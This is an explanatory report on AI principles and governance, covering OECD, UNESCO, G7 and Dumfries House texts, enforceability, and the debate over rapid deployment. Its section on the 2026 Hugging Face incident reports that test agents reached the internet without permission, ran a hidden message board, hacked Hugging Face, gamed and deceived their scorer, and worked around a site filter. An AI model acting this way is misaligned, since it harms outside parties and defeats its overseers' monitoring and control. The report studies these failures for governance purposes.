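# Principles for the responsible rapid deployment of AI: transparency, societal benefit and human oversight

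## What AI principles are and where they came from

AI principles are general statements of what people who build or use artificial intelligence should do. Governments, companies, professional societies, trade unions and campaign groups have published hundreds of documents containing them, most since 2016. In December 2026, a group convened by King Charles III added the Dumfries House Principles. Calls for openness about AI systems, benefit to society and human control recur in these documents.

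Transparency means disclosing information about an AI system to its users, the people it affects, the public, regulators or outside evaluators. Societal benefit is the good a system does for people in general, minus the harm, taking into account who benefits and who is harmed. Human oversight covers the arrangements that let people understand, correct, override or stop a system.

### Models, agents and deployment

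Many governments take their definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies. Under the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an AI system is a machine-based system that takes an input and infers from it what to produce, whether a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or content such as text. The AI model, the part that does the inferring, is a very large mathematical function. Its developer sets the numbers inside it by training it on data. A chatbot is a system built around a model, with a screen to type into, filters, and standing instructions about how to behave.

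A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the label passes to newer models as they arrive. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human input. For example, a chatbot might draft a reply to a customer's complaint for a clerk to send, while an agent could read the complaint, look up the order, issue the refund and write to the customer without waiting for a clerk. The OECD defines neither term, but its definition of an AI system allows for differences in how autonomous systems are and how much they change after release.

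Development is the work of designing a system, gathering data, training the model and testing it. Deployment means putting the system into use, whether by the public, customers or the organisation that built it. A laboratory that uses a new model to write the laboratory's own software has deployed that model, even if nobody outside knows about it. Rapid deployment is deployment at a pace that may outrun testing, rules or institutions' ability to adapt.

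The developer and deployer of an AI system are often different organisations with different knowledge of it. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, give the example of an AI system in financial services. The developer knows more about how the system was trained, while the deployer sees its inputs and outputs. A principle that every "AI company" should be transparent therefore requires different disclosures from each, since a bank that only deploys the system does not have its training records.

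### From principle to law

The idea that people should be told when they are dealing with AI can appear as a principle, a voluntary commitment, soft law or binding law.

A principle sets an aim and leaves open how to reach it. Under the OECD's transparency principle, organisations and individuals active in an AI system's life cycle should make people aware of their interactions with it, including at work. Each of them must decide whether this requires a spoken notice or only a line of small print.

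A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or state that no law compels it to keep. For example, a telephone company might announce that from 1 March its support assistant will open every chat by stating that it is a computer program. This has the same aim as a principle of transparency, but it specifies who will act, what they will do and when.

AI principles are a form of soft law, a category that also includes codes and commitments. Soft law sets expectations but carries no legal penalty of its own. One example is the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, issued in 2023 by the Group of Seven (G7), a group of large industrial democracies. Under the code, developers "are further encouraged" to use labels or disclaimers so that users know, "where possible and appropriate", when they are interacting with AI. This is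 more specific than the OECD's wording because it names a method.

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires the makers of systems that talk directly to people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.

Legal force and precision are separate matters, so a statute can be vaguer than a press release. According to the OECD, its Decisions bind member countries, but its Recommendations, including the one on AI, do not. Recommendations represent a political commitment, and the countries that adhere to them are expected to do their best to implement them.

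There is a respectable case for leaving things that way. Allison-Hope and colleagues argue that laws suit broad direction because they are hard to refine once passed, while voluntary standards suit particular technical problems because industry can update them as the technology changes. They point out that the EU began drafting its AI Act before the prominent advances in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). Their argument is about industry standards, though, and soft law that dozens of governments must agree on can be slow too.

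### The OECD, UNESCO and Hiroshima texts

The OECD's governments adopted their Recommendation on 22 May 2019, and the organisation describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. More than fifty experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society had met four times over the previous winter to work out its content. Forty-two countries adopted the principles at the outset (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the same text. The number of adherents later rose to over 47, according to *Examples of international principles* by Australia's Victorian Law Reform Commission.

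The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Five further recommendations for governments range from funding research to helping workers displaced by AI. Human oversight appears under two of the principles instead of having its own. It is mentioned under human rights, where "capacity for human agency and oversight" is an example of a safeguard, and again under safety.

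That second mention reflects the revision of 3 May 2024. The governments had already rewritten the definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covered generative AI. In 2024 they revised the principles themselves to call for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. They also addressed misinformation, uses that the makers never intended and environmental sustainability, and clarified what information people should receive about a system. The revision came five years after the first text, a long interval for a technology that people deploy quickly. The next progress report is due within five years of the revision, and later ones at least every ten years.

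A wider group of countries, the 193 member states of UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education, science and culture), adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 23 November 2021. UNESCO published it in its present form the following year. The Recommendation includes "human oversight and determination" as one of its ten principles, alongside transparency and explainability. It is also firmer than the OECD's text on particular uses, stating that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, the practice of rating people by their behaviour.

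The ban is firmly worded, but states could apply the recommendation on a "voluntary" basis, according to IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), a news agency report from the week of adoption. The report also noted that UNESCO's members included countries known to carry out the kind of surveillance the text bans. A government could vote for the ban and continue the surveillance. Agreement among 193 states is probably easier to get on those terms.

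The G7's Hiroshima process took a different approach by addressing developers. The leaders began it at their summit in May 2023 and announced the result on 30 October, according to the National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023). The result was a short set of guiding principles and a longer code of conduct that explains them in more detail. The code lists eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Under the code, developers should test a system before deployment, partly through red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They should check for specific dangers, including help with biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves. They should publish a report on each significant new release, covering its capabilities, limits and test results. They should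 also prioritise systems that address the climate crisis, global health and education.

The code covers transparency in detail and societal benefit to some extent, but it has little on human oversight. None of its eleven actions concerns a person's power to override or stop a system. The closest it comes is a general call for AI to be "human-centric".

The G7 leaders wanted developers to follow the code while governments worked out more lasting and detailed rules, and they undertook to propose ways of monitoring whether developers did. Some companies welcomed the code at once. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* praised it for taking promises that companies had made at the White House that July and extending them beyond the United States. Inflection AI endorsed the code, which is a weaker commitment than promising a particular act by a particular date.

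### Two early surveys

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, while African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies. The researchers grouped the principles under eleven headings.

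Transparency was the most common principle in Jobin and colleagues' survey, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents. Beneficence, their term for promoting good, appeared in 41. Avoiding harm appeared in 60, and they inferred that the field prioritised preventing harm over doing good. The survey had no category for human control. The closest, "freedom and autonomy", appeared in 34 documents, but it also covered free expression, consent and freedom from surveillance. Calls for oversight appeared under other categories, as a means to transparency or fairness, so the survey cannot provide a reliable count of documents that call for human control.

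Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), compared thirty-six prominent documents and classified their principles differently. They grouped forty-seven individual principles into themes, including human control of technology and the promotion of human values. Some of the difference between the two surveys therefore comes from how they classified principles. To judge how widely people shared a principle in those years, a reader needs to know what each team counted as an instance of it.

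Later counts broadly agree about transparency. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) reviewed 200 documents, and Architecture & Governance's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus Over the Ethical Use of AI* gives transparency's share as 82.5%, again the highest. All these figures measure how often a word or a related term appeared, not whether the issuers meant the same thing by it, and Jobin and colleagues found that often they did not. Some wanted companies to disclose source code, others the limits of the system, and others how much money had gone into it. Data protection offices and non-profits tended to favour audits, while companies preferred technical solutions. Issuers also differed on who should benefit. Companies tended to mention their customers, while other issuers wrote of "humanity" and one of "all sentient creatures". A review of 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020) similarly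 found agreement on some generic principles but sharp disagreement over what to do in practice.

Both early surveys are now dated, because they describe what people were writing before chatbots reached a mass public and before agents were in common use. In their discussion, Jobin and colleagues complained that it was unclear who should enforce the principles, how to settle conflicts between them, or how an organisation could comply, and that complaint has lasted. They also recorded an existing suspicion that companies were publishing principles to avoid regulation.

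### Five questions about enforcement

Enforceability is the degree to which someone can define a breach, detect it and impose a consequence. The five questions below, which are original to this report, test for enforceability and are used in later sections.

1. Whom does the principle bind? Of the 84 documents in the 2019 survey, 13 did not specify any audience.
2. What must they do? "Be transparent" names a quality, whereas "publish the test results on the day of release" names an act.
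3. What evidence would show that they had done it? It might be a published document, a log, a test that others can repeat.
4. Who checks? The answer may be the company itself, an outside evaluator, a regulator, or nobody.
5. What follows if they fail? Consequences run from embarrassment to a fine or an order to withdraw the system.

The duty to tell people about AI shows how the answers can differ while the aim stays the same.

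| | OECD principle | G7 code | The imagined telephone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Anyone with an active role in an AI system's life | Developers of the most advanced systems | The company |
| To do what? | Make people aware that they are interacting with AI | Use labels or disclaimers, where possible and appropriate | Open every chat with a notice, from 1 March |
| What evidence? | None specified | None specified for labels | The chats themselves |
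| Who checks? | An OECD committee reviews implementation in general, at intervals of years | Nobody at the outset; the leaders promised to propose monitoring tools | Any customer |
| What consequence? | None beyond political expectation | None in the code | Bad publicity |

The telephone company's promise is by far the most modest of the three. It does best on the middle questions because any customer can open a chat and check for the notice. It is also the easiest to abandon. The company could drop the notice in April, and unless a law required it, a customer who saw the change could do little except complain.

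## Why fast deployment is seen as a risk, and the case for speed

Critics of rapid deployment argue that rules fall behind the technology. The OECD's governments, for example, took five years to revise their AI principles, and chatbots came into mass use in the meantime. Critics also argue that competition rewards companies for cutting tests short, that failures are discovered late, and that whoever moves first benefits while other people bear the harms. Defenders of speed reply that delay also harms people, and that one careful company may achieve very little by slowing down.

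### Rules that fall behind

AI is moving faster than governments can follow, according to *AI explained* (Dickinson, 2026), a UN news article on the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly established this panel of forty experts in August 2025. Le Poidevin, who covered the same report for a news agency, wrote that the panel measured the pace by the complexity of the tasks AI can handle, which was doubling every four to seven months.

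If a legislature takes two years to draft a law, pass it and bring it into force, and the complexity of tasks AI systems can handle doubles every seven months, the systems would by then handle tasks about 11 times as complex as when drafting began. If it doubles every four months, the tasks would be 64 times as complex. Complexity is hard to measure precisely and the trend may change, but even at the slower rate, the law would apply to systems quite unlike those the legislators had studied.

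Some people conclude from this that the technology should be delayed until rules are in place, while others conclude that rules are futile because they will be out of date by the time they take effect. A middle course is to write duties that will not date quickly. For example, a duty to test each new model for dangers can stay the same for years if a specialist body keeps the list of dangers up to date.

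Until regulation catches up with AI, someone must bear the burden of proof, and Kyler (2026), in *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*, would place it on the companies. Kyler, who directs an environmental group in the US state of Georgia, applies the precautionary principle, which requires people who propose a risky activity to show that it is acceptable, even if nobody has proved that it causes harm. They must also consider alternatives, and the public must have a part in the decision.

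Kyler's comparisons include nuclear power stations and potentially addictive drugs. Regulators in those fields have established tests that an applicant can pass or fail. No such test exists for a general-purpose AI model, which people will put to thousands of uses, so a strict demand for proof could keep every model off the market, including those that would prevent harm. The principle works better for a single use, such as ranking job applicants, where a company can say in advance what counts as failure.

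### Competition and the race model

A company can skip a test it believes matters because it expects a rival to release first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. The model describes a race to build the first extremely powerful AI, a more extreme case than the ordinary competition to release a better chatbot.

Each team in the model has a capability, *c*, which is how good it is at building AI. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3, so it loses to a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores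 0.4. The weaker team wins because it took fewer precautions, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

How much risk the teams will take depends on how they feel about one another. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

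Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level depends on its lead, *d*, over the team in second place. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below *s* − *d*, where *s* is the leader's level. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore raise its safety until those two payoffs are equal, and no further:

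*s* − *d* = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.5. To overtake it, the second team would have to drop its own safety level to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. Standing aside has the same expected payoff (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), so the second team has no reason to cut safety. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 70%, although no team's technology has changed.

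The overall risk is an average over many possible leads. The figures below are calculated using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with each team's capability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own | Chance of disaster if all capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
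| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity between them increase the risk. More surprisingly, so can information about capability, which means openness does not always help. Teams that know how close the race is have a reason to cut corners, while teams without that information do not know whether cutting corners would gain them anything. But no team in the model can promise a level of safety and then prove that it kept the promise. Letting companies do that is one of the main purposes of published test results and outside evaluators. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and making agreements that take the teams out of the equilibrium, and they concede that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

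They also list some simplifications: all teams share one level of enmity, nobody is uncertain about how safe a project is, and the teams go straight to the equilibrium instead of reacting to one another over time. The model has bigger omissions when applied to everyday deployment. The race happens once and has one winner, and there are no regulators, courts or insurers. Precautions always lower a team's score, whereas a real company might win customers with a more reliable product. Failures are either total or absent, so nobody can learn from a small one.

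In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a force that the model leaves out, which he calls a "race to the top". He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice. Once a few had done so, other companies became much more interested in the practice. His evidence is an anecdote about his own company, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. The model is therefore of little use for estimating the chance of a disaster, but it is more useful for explaining why companies that all want to be careful may each end up less careful than they would like.

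### Failures found late: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The test measured how well the agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, and had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

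| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents, the first entry on an unauthorised message board |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service; OpenAI opens a security incident, and the repairs happen to wipe the message board |
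| 8 July | With tests running again, agents set up a new message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face, informs the company and tells the public |

Fifty-four days passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. People at the company saw some of the activity within days, but the leaders who handled the July outage fixed the damage and restarted the tests without knowing about the message board or understanding what it meant.

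OpenAI already had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, running the model in the set-up ChatGPT customers use could cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both figures are OpenAI's own, calculated in hindsight. If they are roughly right, OpenAI was protecting its customers better than itself and others.

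OpenAI gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days investigating and wrote 91 pages, according to the newsletter Platformer. It also noted that nobody had required OpenAI to publish so much detail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. It does not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry or repairs, and nearly all its data came from 7 to 13 July.

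About 1,200 agents used the message board that week, and about 700 joined the attack, according to a summary of the findings by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within four hours the agents had a general method of cheating on the test, and after that they mostly tried to stop the automatic scorer from noticing. Judging by their written reasoning, agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. In more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had deliberately falsified the record of what a command had done, though these were crude trials that a reader could easily spot. The investigators found few signs that agents were trying to deceive people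 rather than the scorer.

According to OpenAI, many of the agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer, trying to defeat a check that the scorer did not make, so the extra attacks had no effect on their scores.

The incident is imperfect evidence about rapid deployment because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, and the harm occurred during testing, which critics of rapid deployment want more of. A longer test before release would not have prevented it. The incident does support the claim about lateness, since a well-funded company with skilled security staff had the warning signs and took almost two months to understand them.

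The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) lists several more. Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during security tests. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Between April and June, OpenAI's agents hit a UN trade data site more than 16,000 times, working around a filter that blocked them.

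The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chose the incident for its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, dated 21 September. The brief's introductory page calls the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of one way in which people could lose control of AI. The panel did not estimate how likely that is or when it might happen, and it made no recommendations. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it drew two lessons. One is that OpenAI overlooked basic security and that safeguards are advancing more slowly than capabilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

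The panel added that this is "not only a question of speed". Incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of protection made aviation and medicine safer, but AI agents, unlike aircraft, may be able to study their safety procedures and plan around them. In that case, slowing down helps only if developers use the time to change how they train agents.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the panel has misplaced the blame. A company gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits, so in their view the harmful shortcuts were predictable. They object to treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of intent, because they consider it only plausible text, and they would rather hold the company liable than look for a technical fix. OpenAI's own data give their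 view some support. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

Both accounts can be true, because a company can be careless with a system whose training has also gone wrong. However, liability for a near miss is a poor deterrent against a much larger catastrophe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, points out that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, so a court that made OpenAI pay for the actual damage would have charged it very little. Amodei fears that a more capable group of agents with the same faults might, within six to twelve months, be able to take over computers across the internet.

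### Who gains and who pays

Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test and would have gained nothing from its success. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. The person who makes the decision does not bear the harm, and so tends to take too much risk. Torreggiani and colleagues think rapid adoption of AI in general follows this pattern, and they offer two precedents.

The first example is the steam boiler. According to the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, steam-age industrialists opposed regulation on the ground that rapid innovation would make the rules obsolete. Deadly explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s. The second example is social media. Companies raced for users, and internal documents since disclosed in court indicate that the companies knew their products were harming young people. Juries did not return landmark verdicts against Meta and YouTube until 2026.

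Steam boilers are a good precedent for the politics of AI regulation. Industrialists used the old claim that innovation outruns regulation to argue for having no rules while people went on dying. Boilers are a weaker guide to the technology. A boiler explosion is loud, local and easy to count, and an inspector can check a boiler against a known safe pressure. AI is, if anything, harder to govern, because its failures can go unnoticed for weeks, as OpenAI found, and nobody knows the equivalent of a safe pressure.

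Social media is a closer comparison in one respect, because the companies knew about the harm and the people exposed to it did not. The motives differ, though. The court documents suggest that the social media companies carried on despite what they knew, whereas OpenAI says that a warning never reached the people who could have acted. Rules against concealment would address the first problem but do little about the second, which calls for clear procedures on who must report what to whom.

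Both examples are also technologies that went wrong, which makes them a biased sample. Steam power made travel and manufactured goods cheaper for many people who never owned an engine, so it is not quite true that only those who moved first benefited. A fair test would include cases in which caution did the harm. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) mentions one candidate, the resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans". Each year that people keep driving more dangerous cars also does harm, partly to pedestrians, who have as little say as anyone.

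Torreggiani and colleagues argue that fear of losing a competitive advantage justifies rapid adoption only if the safeguards that keep people in control advance at the same rate, but they do not ask for a halt.

### The case for speed

The moral argument for deploying AI quickly is that people die waiting for treatments it could help develop. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei has survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a new treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, delaying it by six months would result in 50,000 preventable deaths. Those victims would never know that a policy was responsible, whereas the victims of a reckless launch are easier to identify.

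If AI raised a country's growth rate by one percentage point and the country started a year late, its income would be about 1% lower in every later year than without the delay. It is less certain whether AI will raise growth. Le Poidevin reported the UN panel's view that AI was already speeding up work on drugs and vaccines, but that nobody could yet tell whether productivity gains would lead to wider growth.

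Defenders of speed also argue that people learn about a technology by using it. If developers release a series of slightly better systems, schools, courts and security teams can adjust to each one, and developers find faults that laboratory tests would have missed. Holding systems back until a far stronger one is ready would force everyone to adjust at once. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause on training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because studying weak models to understand dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from the models of 2026.

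Learning from use works only if failures are small, somebody notices them, and the next step waits until the lesson has been understood. OpenAI did learn from what happened in July, and now requires monitoring on all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within thirty minutes that the alarm was false. But agents had already shown the same behaviour in May, and OpenAI restarted its tests in July without having understood it. Amodei's argument has also become an argument for slowing down, because if models are worth studying, that is a reason to take the time to study them.

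Competition is another argument for speed. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A company that stops alone soon falls behind, and the new leader may care less about safety. Amodei regards a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not be allowed to build the most powerful systems first.

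Armstrong and colleagues' model helps to show both the strength of this argument and its weakness. A team with a longer lead can take more safety precautions and still stay ahead, so a lead is worth having, but it improves safety only if the team uses it to take those precautions. Every team can also reason that the others will not wait, and when all of them act on that reasoning, they create the race that each was afraid of.

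Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI will be transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out this idea earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. If institutions already slow AI's effects, there is less need to slow its development in the laboratory as well.

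This also weakens the argument about lost lives. If trials are holding up a new drug, a model that arrives six weeks late may not delay any patient's treatment. Kapoor and colleagues would put the effort into making trials faster and more efficient and society more resilient to AI's failures. They grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to people who treat existing arrangements as worth preserving for their own sake.

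Hospitals and courts slow AI down because a doctor or a judge stands between the system and its effects, but nobody stood between OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. This check is also weaker inside AI companies, where staff can use a new model as soon as it is ready. Amodei says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that this extends to open-ended research, and in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. How reassuring slow institutions are depends a good deal on who is right.

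### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI had also paused training, but in response to the Hugging Face breach.

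Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. The next day the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a much lower figure in Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The median effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities in the group's model was two to three days, which Lifland thought was slightly too low. The group also estimated the effect of a waiting period between finishing a new model and using it to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

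| Measure | Estimated median effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period, kept up for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later |

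The six-week delay shrinks to a few days because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. When pretraining starts in January, the staff will have better methods than they had in November, so they will make up most of the lost time. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again with each new model and interrupts the use of one model to speed up work on the next. These numbers come from simulations with wide uncertainty, and the group that ran them favours a much longer slowdown.

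Amodei and the forecasters were measuring different things. A six-week delay can seriously hurt a company whose competitor is three months behind, yet barely change when someone builds a dangerous system. Neither figure measures whether the delay achieved its purpose, which was to improve one model's security and alignment. Outsiders will have little evidence of that until Anthropic or its evaluators publish results.

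The deeper disagreement is over how much time would be enough. Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are needed, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If American companies lead Chinese developers by six to twelve months, they could not take even one extra year without falling behind, unless China slows down too.

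## How principles are drafted and what they say

A set of ten principles on AI was published at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, four days after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. People from Anthropic and several of its competitors contributed to it. One principle is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". This leaves open how much prudence is enough, so companies racing one another can all accept it, and so can someone who thinks a six-week delay is far too short.

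### From Dumfries House to Buckingham Palace

King Charles III held the first meeting on 17 September at Dumfries House, a country house in Ayrshire, Scotland, and the headquarters of his charity, the King's Foundation. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) lists guests including Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia; Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief; people from Anthropic; and Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the King urged them to keep AI under human control. He also asked them to consider jointly championing a set of principles.

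The British king has no say over what AI companies release. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI gave two reasons why the companies still came: an invitation to the palace is prestigious, and Britain has a voice in AI without being one of the two countries that lead it (*King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026).

After the September meeting, the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private discussions among leaders from the United States and Europe, took over the drafting. It developed the text in confidential talks with the participants, according to its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The work took 78 days from the first meeting to publication, whereas the OECD's governments needed five years to revise their principles. A small invited group can work fast enough to keep up with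 the technology, which dozens of governments cannot do.

Confidentiality probably helped, since people from rival companies speak more freely when nobody will quote them. It also hides how the principles were negotiated. The King acknowledged robust debate and some disagreement, but the launch statement does not identify the disputed points, so readers cannot tell which sentences were weakened during drafting or who wanted them changed.

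### The ten principles

The document is five pages long, and each principle comes with a set of "practical implications". Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the principles and relays some of the implications from a report by Politico, while Faisal describes others. In short form, with the reported detail where there is any, they are:

1. AI is "an essential engine of human progress".
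2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power carries responsibility and should be accountable. No person, company or country should gain unchecked power through AI.
5. Human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate". Some decisions must stay with a human, and people should be able to appeal to a human about others.
6. The principles cover the physical world, including robots and self-driving cars, as well as the digital one.
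7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. The benefits and burdens of AI should be shared fairly, including its use of energy, water and land.
9. AI can and should create more fulfilling work. Companies should protect the entry-level jobs in which young people start.
10. AI can and should widen the benefits of education, especially for young and disadvantaged people.

The document also says that children and vulnerable adults need special protection from manipulation by AI, and that developers must address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future.

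Only the third and fifth principles have the word "must" in their headlines. The first states a belief about AI and the sixth sets the scope of the others, so neither assigns a task. None of the ten headlines names a company, government or anyone else who has to act. "AI must serve people" places the duty on a technology, which leaves open whether the developer, the business that deploys the system or the state is responsible.

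The wording on transparency has a similar gap. A chatbot that identifies itself as a chatbot and indicates when an answer is uncertain is arguably honest and transparent by design. Its developer could meet that standard while keeping every safety test result secret. The G7's code is clearer because it calls for developers to publish a report on each significant new release.

The fourth principle applies most obviously to some of the organisations that helped write it. Faisal points out that the companies involved build most of the world's leading AI models and the chips that run them. These companies are probably the best placed to gain unchecked power through AI, but the principles create no body to oversee them.

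### Reserved decisions and appeals

The document is most concrete about human accountability. Faisal holds that decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom must stay with a human. For the "most consequential" decisions in which AI plays a part, such as those about medical care, schooling, court cases or security, Thesis9 reports that people should have a human to appeal to.

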